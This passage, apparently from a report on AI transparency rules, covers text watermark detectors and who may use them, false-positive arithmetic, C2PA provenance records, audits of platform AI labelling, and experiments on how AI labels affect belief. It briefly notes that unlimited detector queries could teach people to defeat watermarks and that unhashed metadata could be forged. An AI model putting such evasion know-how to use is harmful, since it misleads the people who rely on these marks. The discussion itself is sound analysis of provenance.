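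The objection is fairly weak for proofreading, because a lightly edited text contains so few of Claude's words that a detector will often find nothing. It is stronger for translation, because Claude chooses every word and the text therefore carries a full watermark, although the European Commission's guidelines do not require one. Stan's comparison with the unlabelled article also mixes up two duties, since editorial review removes the need for a visible label but not the need for the hidden mark.

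CREATe, a university research centre on copyright, makes the broader criticism that this kind of watermark flags both too much and too little. It can flag a person's own report because Claude translated it, and miss a fully generated answer because the answer was short. Better detectors would reduce the second problem but not the first, because the watermark is in the model's wording, and the ideas may be somebody else's.

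### Who may use the detectors

Anthropic said in August that it would "soon" offer an interface for checking text. In early December the detector was still in private preview, open to eligible organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools, and to some businesses that must verify their own output. OpenAI considers applications case by case. Its detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and nothing about the user or the prompt. Google's public checker in Gemini handles images, video and audio but not pasted text, according to Vappingo, a proofreading company. Google has published the SynthID-Text software, but outsiders can't use it to check Gemini's text because they lack Google's key.

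On 2 December, the day the transition period for older systems ended, the news site EUobserver published *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026). The article reported that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

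OpenAI lets the public check images and, since July, audio (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It keeps its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The Code of Practice permits this. Another argument for restricting access is that people can learn how to defeat a watermark if they can query its detector without limit.

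But when access to a detector is restricted, a reader who receives a suspicious message can't check it. Nemecek and colleagues add that a person whose writing a detector wrongly flags can contest the result only through the company that produced it. Delbianco and colleagues argue that the Code gives companies that would prefer little scrutiny less reason to improve their detectors. It lets a company restrict its detector while detection is unreliable, and reliability depends partly on how much the company invests in detection.

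For now, text watermarks can help an investigator trace a document, which is one of the goals of disclosure rules, but the investigator has to approach each company separately. The watermarks do almost nothing to inform the public directly.

### What a positive result means

The share of positive results that are correct depends not only on the false-positive rate but also on how common marked text is among the passages people check. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that 99% of positive results are correct.

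Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 readers' letters, each about 200 tokens long, and 2% of them are watermarked. The detector catches 80% of the watermarked letters and wrongly flags 1% of the others, in line with OpenAI's figures for psychology text.

- Of the 200 marked letters, it flags 160.
- Of the 9,800 unmarked letters, it flags 98.

Of the newspaper's 258 flagged letters, 160, or about 62%, carry the mark, so nearly four in ten accusations based on these flags would be wrong. If readers had edited their letters heavily enough to lower the detection rate to 17%, the detector would flag only 34 marked letters but still 98 unmarked ones, so about 26% of the flagged letters would carry the mark.

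The same detector's hits are much more reliable where marked text is common. If half of the letters carried the mark, about 99% of the hits would be correct. An editor who has good reason to suspect a particular letter can therefore trust a hit more than one who tests every letter. Checking many texts also makes at least one false alarm likely. A teacher who tests 100 essays that students wrote without AI has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that the errors are independent.

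A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss many short watermarked passages. In the single-round example, cutting the false-positive bound from 1% to 0.1% raises the threshold for 200 tokens from 0.607 to 0.631. Unedited watermarked passages score 0.625 on average, so the detector would miss more than half of those of this length.

These calculations count a hit as correct if the mark is present, but a teacher or editor may need to know more than that. Anthropic says that a detected mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Nemecek and colleagues note that published error rates for such mixed text are sparse because researchers usually set thresholds on unmarked text. A negative result doesn't settle authorship either, because each company's detector recognises only its own key. Claude's detector wouldn't flag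 an essay from Gemini, for example.

OpenAI raised a related worry in 2024, when it explained why it had not released a text watermark it had built. It feared that detection would most burden people who write in a second language and rely on AI for help. Researchers have found that ordinary AI-detection software wrongly flags non-native English writers more often, but that software has no key and classifies text by its style. A watermark detector doesn't use style, so it should not mistake plain or formulaic English for AI output. It can still single out the same people if they use AI to translate their own writing. If a student writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the whole translation will be watermarked, and the detector will correctly find the mark.

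## Provenance records and AI labels on social platforms

Image and video files, unlike a chatbot's plain-text replies, can carry a provenance record, usually in the C2PA format, also called Content Credentials. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the format in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In October 2023 Leica released the first consumer camera that signs its photographs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's editing programs and many image generators now attach records too. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata.

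Technology companies promised that platforms would read provenance records and label AI content automatically. Audits since October 2025 show that labelling has improved, but platforms still miss much AI content, including files with marks that their software could read.

### How a record works

Take a realistic picture of a flooded town square that somebody generates with ChatGPT. C2PA (2025) explains how programs make and check its record:

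1. The generator writes statements about the file. Every record needs at least two. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other ties the record to the file, usually through a hash, a short code that software computes from the file's data and that changes if the data change.
2. The generator bundles the statements and signs them with a secret key. A certificate, of the kind that secures websites, links the key to a named organisation, in this case OpenAI.
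3. Checking software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks the signature, and whether the certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list.

The platform then decides whether to show the result to users.

If the picture is edited in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new record and keeps the old one as an "ingredient", so the file contains a history of its edits. A program that doesn't support C2PA may change the picture without updating the record. The hash then no longer matches, and the check fails.

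### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that an identifiable signer vouched for certain statements about a file and that the protected part of the file hasn't changed since, but not that the statements are true. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, and C2PA acknowledges that the format can't establish whether a statement is true. For example, someone could display an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its photos, and the record would correctly state that the camera took the photograph.

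Critics also dispute how much of the file the record protects. C2PA's guide describes a binding between the record and the file that breaks if the file changes at all. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) objects that the specification lets the signer leave some parts of the file out of the hash, so a forger could alter metadata stored there without triggering a warning. The paper also accuses some of the format's promoters of overstating what the format delivers.

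A missing provenance record shows almost nothing about how a picture was made. The picture may come from a generator or an ordinary camera that doesn't add records, or its record may have been lost before the picture reached the viewer.

### From the generator to the feed

The picture of the flooded square can lose its provenance record before a stranger sees it. ChatGPT attaches a record to the file, but a screenshot doesn't include it, and uploading the original file often removes it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that platforms commonly strip metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

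A platform can read the record before discarding it, but it may check for a different format. Andy Parsons, an Adobe executive who helped establish C2PA, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that platforms sometimes use the data only internally. A platform that adds a label may put it in a description that viewers have to open. If someone saves the picture and posts it on another platform, that copy no longer has the record.

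The watermark that the Code of Practice also requires can survive much of this treatment, but a platform needs the right detector to find it.

### Image generators before the duty applied

Many generators added no mark before the law required one. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 popular image generators, chosen from Google and App Store search results and from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They gave each tool a neutral prompt, "A PhD student", and a deepfake prompt, usually for Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the images, documentation and any public code for marks.

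Only 19 of the 50 tools (38%) put a machine-readable mark on their images, and five of those marked only some of them. Twelve tools used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, with Google's Gemini using both. Eight of the ten tools from companies that ran their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 used another company's model, and that company's watermark often did not carry over. Large companies probably produce far more images than small apps, so the share of AI images with a mark was probably higher than 38%.

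Visible labels were rarer, with only nine tools (18%) putting one on the image. Five of the nine let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. The 2025 version of the paper gives a headline figure of 8%, which matches the four tools whose labels users couldn't remove. The journal version, *Missing the Mark* (2026), gives 18%.

### Three tests of platforms before August 2026

In October 2025, The Washington Post made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record, and posted it to eight platforms using their default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and only in the description. All eight platforms removed the record. A single clip can't show how often platforms label AI videos, but it is better evidence that they remove records, because a platform probably processes most videos in the same way.

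Indicator published a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and other companies' file formats are unlikely to explain those failures.

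For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC broke down some of the results by generator:

| Platform | Share labelled | Results by generator |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from Google and OpenAI, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | All from OpenAI, some from Meta, none from Google |
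| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, none from Meta |
| TikTok | About 33% | None from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some from Meta |

LinkedIn recognised every file from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta. According to IPTC, this is because Meta recorded the use of AI in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA. LinkedIn read C2PA but not the ordinary field, and Instagram seemed to do the opposite. Pinterest read both, but could not handle Google's C2PA records, which were more complex than OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that generators record the use of AI in both places.

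Indicator found that the device used for the upload, as well as the format, affected whether a label appeared. A user who posted a properly marked file therefore couldn't predict whether viewers would see a label.

### What changed after August 2026

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's transparency duties took effect. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, posted them on four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. They posted only the videos on YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

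| Platform | Uploads labelled | Files missed |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Kling image and video, Luma video |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | OpenAI image and video, Luma image and video, Adobe, Kling and Runway images |
| X | 7 of 17 | Everything from Meta, CapCut, Adobe, HappyHorse, Kling and Luma |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | OpenAI, Grok and Kling videos |

Excluding Luma's two files, which had only a visible watermark, the platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads with a machine-readable mark, or 65%. TikTok did not label either OpenAI file, even though both had valid C2PA records, which TikTok lists among the signals it uses.

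Instagram seems to have improved since March. It labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, whereas in March it labelled only 15 of the 105 images Indicator had made with those companies' tools. Five files are too few to estimate a rate, but Instagram would be very unlikely to label all five if it were still missing six images in seven. YouTube may have become less reliable, since it missed OpenAI's video after labelling all of OpenAI's content in March.

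The researchers also downloaded their posts to see which marks had survived. The platforms had removed most of the original metadata, but OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still recognise each company's content. TikTok was the only platform that consistently put a new mark in the file when it added a label, so that another platform could read it after a repost.

These tests were easy because the files came straight from the generator, so the same researchers also examined posts already in circulation. In late August they collected 10,722 posts by searching for words linked to public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "police", and for AI-related words such as "deepfake". They inspected a random sample of 500 by eye. Of the deepfakes they identified, 43 came from searches for the risk-related words, and platforms had labeled only 14 of these (33%). The median deepfake in the sample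 had 160,000 views.

With only 43 deepfakes, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The inspectors also counted only content with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they couldn't identify as artificial had an AI label. Still, a labeling rate of 33% in circulation, compared with 61% for fresh uploads, is what one would expect if many files reach the platform without marks, either because they lost them or never had any.

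Both figures predate the 2 December deadline for older generators, so an audit of content made since then would be a fairer test of the EU duty.

### Public detectors for images and video

A reader who suspects that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated can check it. C2PA's free Verify page reads provenance records, OpenAI has a page that checks images for its marks, and Google's Gemini app can look for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Watermark checkers are more useful than provenance readers for social media posts, because these have often lost their provenance records.

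Knowing which company's detector to use is difficult. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS found that only six of 13 companies with widely used generators offered a dedicated public detector.

When companies share a watermark, readers have fewer checkers to try. In the September test, Google's checker found SynthID in images from OpenAI and Runway as well as Gemini, so one query could identify an image from any of the three companies.

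### The platforms' case

Platforms already label a lot of AI content. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos by November 2025, according to ProPakistani's *59% of TikTok Feeds is AI Slop* (2026), and Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule* puts the total at more than three billion by the summer of 2026. These totals show that TikTok is making an effort, but not what share of its AI videos it labels, because it hasn't said how many it missed. Three billion labels would cover about 91% of the AI videos if users had posted 3.3 billion, but only 20% if they had posted 15 billion.

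Automatic detection has also replaced some labelling by users. Audits in 2025 found that creators had applied most of the labels, but by August 2026 they accounted for only about 40% of labels on Instagram and TikTok. YouTube introduced a new detection system in May 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on a much larger share of videos uploaded from July onwards.

Reports conflict on whether Meta labels AI-made adverts. According to Compare the Cloud, Meta has scanned every advert on Facebook and Instagram since 1 June 2026 and labelled those made with generative AI. But Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that Resemble AI found almost no disclosure in Meta adverts it had flagged as AI-made. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it benefits from alarming results, and some of the adverts it flagged may not have been made with AI.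 A count of disclosures in the files could also miss labels that Meta displays around the advert.

The platforms' strongest argument is that false labels do harm. Meta put its "Made with AI" label on photographers' real pictures, then changed the wording to "AI info" after they complained, according to SocialPilot's *How LinkedIn, Instagram, YouTube, and TikTok Are Downranking AI Slop*. A false label on a news photograph can cast doubt on the event as well as the picture. The new wording is less accusatory but also less informative. YouTube has also mislabelled human-made posts, according to AI Directory.

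Even a small error rate produces many false labels on a large platform. If a platform received 100 million genuine photographs a day and wrongly labelled one in 1,000 as AI-generated, it would mislabel 100,000 a day. Relying on signed records avoids most of these errors but misses every AI-generated image that lacks one. Software that judges how a picture looks can catch some of those images but also produces more false labels.

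An appeal process would limit the harm from wrong labels. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal against an AI label on human-made work. YouTube now lets creators remove labels that its new detection system applied, but not those based on more reliable signals such as C2PA. This is a sensible compromise, although it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels.

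None of these audits measured how often platforms mislabel genuine content. A platform that labelled every post as AI would have scored 100% in the upload tests, so a regulator using the same method would also need to upload real photographs.

### Technology, incentives and the law

Technical limits explain little of platforms' failure to label files that arrive with their marks intact. In the September test, at least one platform recognised content from each of the ten tools, and all four recognised everything from Gemini. The remaining technical problems with these files are mostly mismatched formats and incomplete software, which engineers can fix. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

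Labeling is technically difficult when an AI-generated file has lost its marks or came from a generator that never added any. The platform has no record to read, and judging pictures by their appearance is unreliable. These files probably include many of the most harmful ones, since people who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid marks.

Weak incentives help explain why platforms have been slow to fix the easier problems. Some studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that people engage less with AI-labelled posts, which gives creators and platforms a reason to avoid labels. Companies that make AI generators have a similar incentive, since some charge users to remove a visible label. But platforms also want to keep large amounts of low-effort AI content from driving users away, and labels help them find and limit it. Instagram's improvement suggests that commercial motives,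 public criticism or the prospect of regulation can produce change even without a direct duty to label.

EU law has a gap because it binds the two ends of the chain more firmly than the middle. If a private individual posts the picture of the flooded square as a real photograph, and the platform removes OpenAI's record and shows no label, viewers aren't told that AI made it. Yet nobody has broken the AI Act's transparency rules, which exempt the individual and generally don't bind a platform that only hosts the picture.

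The Digital Services Act fills only part of this gap, because it lets very large platforms choose measures other than labels. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the Commission's election guidelines recommend that these platforms label deceptive AI content and keep the label when users share it. In practice, platforms often ask uploaders to declare such content. China and California have gone further by passing laws that apply directly to platforms.

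Regulators also lack the figures they need to hold platforms to these recommendations. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions. Almost all the actions Instagram reported against synthetic media were removals or demotions, and its entries don't show how many AI posts it labelled or missed.

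## Visible AI labels: what experiments show about belief and persuasion

After a platform displays a label, viewers still have to notice it, understand it and change their minds. Researchers test these steps in experiments that randomly assign who sees a label, so they can attribute any difference in belief between the groups to the label. In most of these experiments, an AI label makes people somewhat more doubtful of a picture. But AI labels seem to do little to make written arguments less persuasive, and they can also lower belief in true claims.

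### The German Instagram experiment

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested AI labels on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each saw 12 mock Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six contained AI-made or AI-altered images that had circulated online, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring, and six contained genuine news photographs. Participants rated how sure they were that the event in each image had taken place.

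A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, picked at random, with a line below it explaining that the post contained media made with artificial intelligence. A third group saw the label "Misleading" instead, with a line saying that the post might mislead.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the "AI-generated" label lowered perceived authenticity by 9.1 points, almost the same as the 9.3 points for "Misleading". In standard deviations, which allow comparison across different scales, the drops were 0.27 and 0.28. The true effect of the "AI-generated" label could plausibly be from 0.13 to 0.42 standard deviations, or about half to one and a half times the estimate.

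The participants were 31 years old on average, fewer than 1% were 65 or over, and most had strong internet skills. Older participants and those with weaker skills were more likely to think the AI images were real. The experiment therefore gives little information about the people who may need labels most.

### The implied authenticity effect

Participants who had seen labels also rated unlabelled posts 1.9 points more authentic than the control group did. This implied authenticity effect was about a fifth as large as the direct effect of a label. A viewer who learns that a platform labels AI images may assume that the platform checked an unlabelled image and found it genuine.

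Whether this does harm depends on which unlabelled posts become more credible. Belief in genuine photographs rose by 2.4 points, which is an improvement because the events they showed had happened. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The sample was too small to establish whether the effect differs between the two kinds of image.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform must label before labels do more good than harm. Suppose that a label lowers belief in a fake by 9.1 points, and that the presence of labels raises belief in every unlabelled fake by 1.9 points. If the platform labels a share *s* of the fakes, average belief in fakes changes by

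−9.1 × *s* + 1.9 × (1 − *s*).

The average fall in belief is zero when *s* is about 17%. Below that level, people would believe fakes slightly more than if there were no labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 33% of the deepfakes they identified in circulation, which would give a fall of about 1.7 points. At 61%, the rate for their own test uploads, the fall would be about 4.8 points.

The estimate assumes that the implied authenticity effect stays the same whatever share of fakes the platform labels. But the effect may grow as that share rises, because viewers then have better reason to treat a missing label as a sign that content is authentic.

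Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labelling only some AI images makes unlabelled content look more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments, with 11,044 respondents judging political news posts, in which it did. But Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. They attribute this to two reactions that cancelled out. Seeing labels led people to assume that later unlabelled images were authentic, but it also made them more suspicious of images in general. The evidence suggests that the effect is real but small, and that it may disappear where labels make people warier of images in general.

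An experiment on fact-checkers' warnings suggests that labeling genuine content could help. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), as recounted by Pawelczyk and colleagues, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people believe those headlines less but believe headlines without warnings more. The increase was about a third the size of the decrease. When the researchers also put a "Verified" label on some headlines, people stopped treating a missing warning as a sign of truth. A "human-made" label on genuine photographs might do the same for AI content. YouTube has a similar "Captured with a camera" notice for videos whose provenance record confirms it, but it appears in the video description.

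### Why a labelled argument still persuades

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, tested written arguments on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four policies, including paying college athletes and allowing research on climate geoengineering, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Each participant read one message. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" had generated it, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

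On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by only 0.1 points between people who saw the AI label and those who saw no label. The label's effect could plausibly range from a 1.7-point decrease to a 2.0-point increase, so it probably removed less than a fifth of the message's effect, if it removed any. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed that AI was the author, which suggests that they had noticed it. The label also did not significantly change how accurate participants thought the message was.

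This result is compatible with the German one because pictures and arguments support beliefs in different ways. A photograph of a flooded square is evidence of a flood because a camera recorded the scene, and an AI-generated picture doesn't provide that evidence. An argument for paying college athletes consists of reasons, which a reader can weigh without knowing who wrote them. Participants also answered different questions. The Germans judged whether an event had happened, and the Americans said whether they supported a policy.

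*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) describes a British experiment in which 3,861 adults were shown an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a round "AI" icon. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also made readers less interested in learning about the policy but did not change their support for it.

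The sample is the best of any experiment described here, because the survey company recruited people from randomly chosen addresses instead of using volunteers from a website. The finding on support is less certain, because Wang and colleagues did not ask about support before people read the article. The article may have persuaded few of them, in which case there was little persuasion for the label to reduce.

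The American experiment did measure support beforehand, but its label was unusual. Participants read that the message came from an expert AI model "trained in U.S. policy", which sounds more like a recommendation than a warning. The word "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI, which could explain why perceived accuracy fell in Britain but not in the United States. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people held firm views, so that the messages had a chance to persuade. Their result may not apply to messages about well-known election candidates or messages that rely on invented facts.

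### True claims and false claims

In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judge 24 social media posts each. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images, in all four combinations. One post used a human-made image with the false claim that an unknown species had appeared in Chernobyl. Another used an AI-generated image with the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the television series *Wednesday*.

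A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-generated" in the corner of every AI image. The last group saw faulty labels, which were missing from a third of the AI images and wrongly added to a third of the human-made images. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group.

| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on judgements |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More correct: 84.9% rejected the claim, up from 82.1% |
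| AI-generated | True | Less correct: fewer people believed the claim |
| Human-made | False | Less correct: fewer people rejected the claim |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

Labels therefore helped slightly with the problem they targeted. They would lead 28 more out of every 1,000 people to correctly reject a false claim with an AI image. Across all the posts, however, participants who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They accepted 41% of the true claims, compared with 43% in the control group, and both groups accepted 28% of the false ones.

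The pattern suggests that many participants used the "AI-generated" label to judge whether a claim was true. They became more sceptical of labelled posts and less sceptical of false posts without a label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the reduced scepticism, which is that labels draw attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks such as genuine photographs with false captions. Participants still relied on the labelling system when it made mistakes, and were more likely to believe false claims whose AI images had no label.

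Some features of the experiment limit how far these findings apply. The researchers could not find enough true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. Unlike ordinary users, participants were told to look for false claims, and those in the groups with labels were also told that the platform had a labelling system. Labels also had little room to help, because 82% of the control group already rejected the false claims with AI images.

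*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* similarly found that labels made people less likely to believe political posts and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. *It Works When It Works* again differed, finding that the label did not change how truthful participants thought the image was, although they understood from the label that AI had made it.

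More alarmingly, an experiment in China found that an AI label made false posts more credible. In spring 2024, researchers showed 433 people eight science posts in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, four accurate and four based on known health rumours. A random selection carried a red notice at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". On a five-point scale, the label raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points and lowered that of accurate posts by about 0.2.

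The label removed participants' discernment, which is how much more people believe true items than false ones. Participants rated accurate posts about 0.8 points above false ones without labels, but rated the two about equally with labels. The researchers suggest that readers see AI as objective about facts but poor at explaining them, and that the Chinese public views AI more favourably than Western audiences do. They did not test either explanation.

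Lawmakers should not rely on this result until somebody repeats it. It comes from only eight posts, and the researchers deliberately picked false posts that earlier readers had found unconvincing, which left plenty of room for credibility to rise. The rise also differed by topic. Among people with average attitudes to AI, false claims about food gained about one point, which implies a much smaller gain for those about disease. No other experiment described here found that attaching an AI label to false claims made them more believable.

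### "Made with AI" and "may mislead"

A process label describes how content was made, while a harm label warns that it may mislead. The EU's rules require process labels. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants then did an unrelated task before rating how much they believed the claim in the post.

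| Experiment | Label | Fall in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | "AI-generated" | 0.14 |
| October 2023 | "False" | 0.23 |
| October 2023 | "Manipulated" | 0.27 |
| December 2023 | Altered, and could mislead | 0.28 |
| December 2023 | AI-generated, and could mislead | 0.34 |

In the first experiment, "Manipulated" reduced belief significantly more than "AI-generated" did, but the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. Based on the second experiment's figures, the AI wording and the "could mislead" wording each reduced belief by a little over 0.2 standard deviations when used alone. Together they reduced it by 0.34, less than the sum of the two separate effects. One likely reason is that many people already take "AI-generated" as a warning.

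Participants' descriptions support this reading. They said "AI-generated" was much better than "misleading" at explaining how the content was made. But they also said every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although the AI label contained no information about that.

The near-identical results for the two labels in Germany are weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter, because the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned artificial intelligence. Pawelczyk and colleagues were therefore comparing a process label with a label that combined both kinds.

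Wording had a clearer effect on what people said they would do. In the first American experiment, the "AI-generated" label made almost no difference to whether people said they would share or like the post, while the other labels made them less likely to say they would do either. Wittenberg and colleagues note that the "AI-generated" label may therefore suit a rule meant only to inform people. A rule meant to slow the spread of deceptive images would need stronger wording or another measure, such as showing the post to fewer people.

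Harm labels are harder to apply, however. A platform's software can add "AI-generated" whenever it finds a mark in a file, but somebody has to investigate a claim before calling it misleading. Process labels can also be hard to apply correctly. One image in the German experiment was a photograph of the climate activist Greta Thunberg with the words on her sign changed, possibly with ordinary editing software. Labeling that picture "AI-generated" might be false, even though "misleading" would be correct.

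Vague AI labels can make people more likely to avoid information than clear labels or no label. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from two experiments with 760 participants in simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. The researchers attribute it to the discomfort of receiving conflicting signals. The finding is a reason not to replace a plain statement with a label like Meta's "AI info", which does not make clear what AI did.

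Platforms seem to have little reason to fear that explaining in more detail what AI changed will reduce engagement. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants saw AI images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. They found the more detailed labels more transparent, and the extra detail did not change how much they engaged with the images, though the sample is small.

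### Size and position

The American experiments used a small banner below the image. Some participants later said they had missed it at first, even though they saw only one post. More people would presumably miss it in a busy feed. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that a screen covering the image until the viewer clicks would be harder to overlook but would have its own drawbacks.

Making labels more prominent could also strengthen the implied authenticity effect. In Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment on fact-checkers' warnings, larger and more noticeable warnings reduced belief in marked headlines more, but also increased belief in unmarked ones more. The ratio between the two effects stayed at about three to one. If AI labels work the same way, larger labels make it more important to label most of the fakes.

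These experiments don't directly test the label that the EU's Code of Practice prescribes, whose main element is the letters "AI". Participants in Germany, Britain and China read at least one full sentence about AI, and those in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment read "AI-generated". A two-letter icon gives viewers less information, so its effects may differ.

### Will people stop noticing?

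People may stop paying attention to AI labels as they multiply, which psychologists call habituation. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, warns that people could overlook labels when they matter most, such as during an election. His evidence comes from banner adverts and cookie notices, not from AI labels.

AI labels can reasonably be compared with cookie notices and banner adverts, but people don't have to click through an AI label to reach the content, and unlike a banner advert, it is about the content it accompanies, since it bears on whether a picture is real. Wittenberg and colleagues cite more relevant studies of other warnings, which suggest that labels have less effect when people see them repeatedly. They could not check this for AI labels because each participant saw only one post.

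Direct evidence on AI labels comes only from short sessions. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that disclosing AI use changes how people evaluate faces, based on recordings of brain activity and eye movements. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants saw about a dozen labels within minutes, and the labels still affected their judgements on average. Neither result shows how people would respond after seeing labels every day for a year.

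AI labels could also lose their effect on people who still notice them, as they get used to AI-written news. In the British experiment, Wang and colleagues first gave half the participants a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news. The label lowered perceived accuracy less in that group than in the other. A smaller effect would weaken a rule that relies on labels to make people suspicious, but not one whose goal is to inform them.

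AI labels may also lose their effect if almost every post carries one, because readers would have few unlabeled posts to compare them with. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with profiles of Airbnb hosts. All the profiles were human-written, but the researchers told participants that AI had written some or all of them. Participants trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less, but only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI writing.

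People will therefore probably get used to AI labels, but nobody yet knows how quickly or how much. The "AI-generated" label had a larger effect in Germany in 2025 than in the United States in 2023, which gives no sign of a decline. But the comparison is weak because the experiments also differed in country, images and questions.

### From the laboratory to the feed

Laboratory experiments randomly assign who sees a label, so they can show that the label causes a change in belief when people look at a post and then answer a question about it. They are much worse at predicting the size of the effect on a real platform, where people scroll quickly and nobody asks them whether the event in the post happened.

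Differences in attention alone could make labels much less effective in a social media feed. The experiment did not measure how many of the German participants noticed the labels, but suppose, for illustration, that 90% did and that only 30% of people scrolling through a feed would. If labels affect only those who notice them, the fall in belief would shrink from 9.1 points to about 3.

A real feed also gives people other reasons to believe a post. Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names and left out likes and comments, so that popularity would not influence the answers. On Instagram, a viewer may trust a picture because a friend posted it or because thousands of people seem to have accepted it. Half of the images in the experiment were AI-made or AI-altered, and that proportion also affects how suspicious people are.

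Some effects of labels may be larger outside the laboratory. Researchers choose the posts in these experiments, so they cannot observe whether a label would have discouraged somebody from making or sharing a fake. The experiments therefore do not measure the discloser route, which produced much of the benefit of trans fat labelling.

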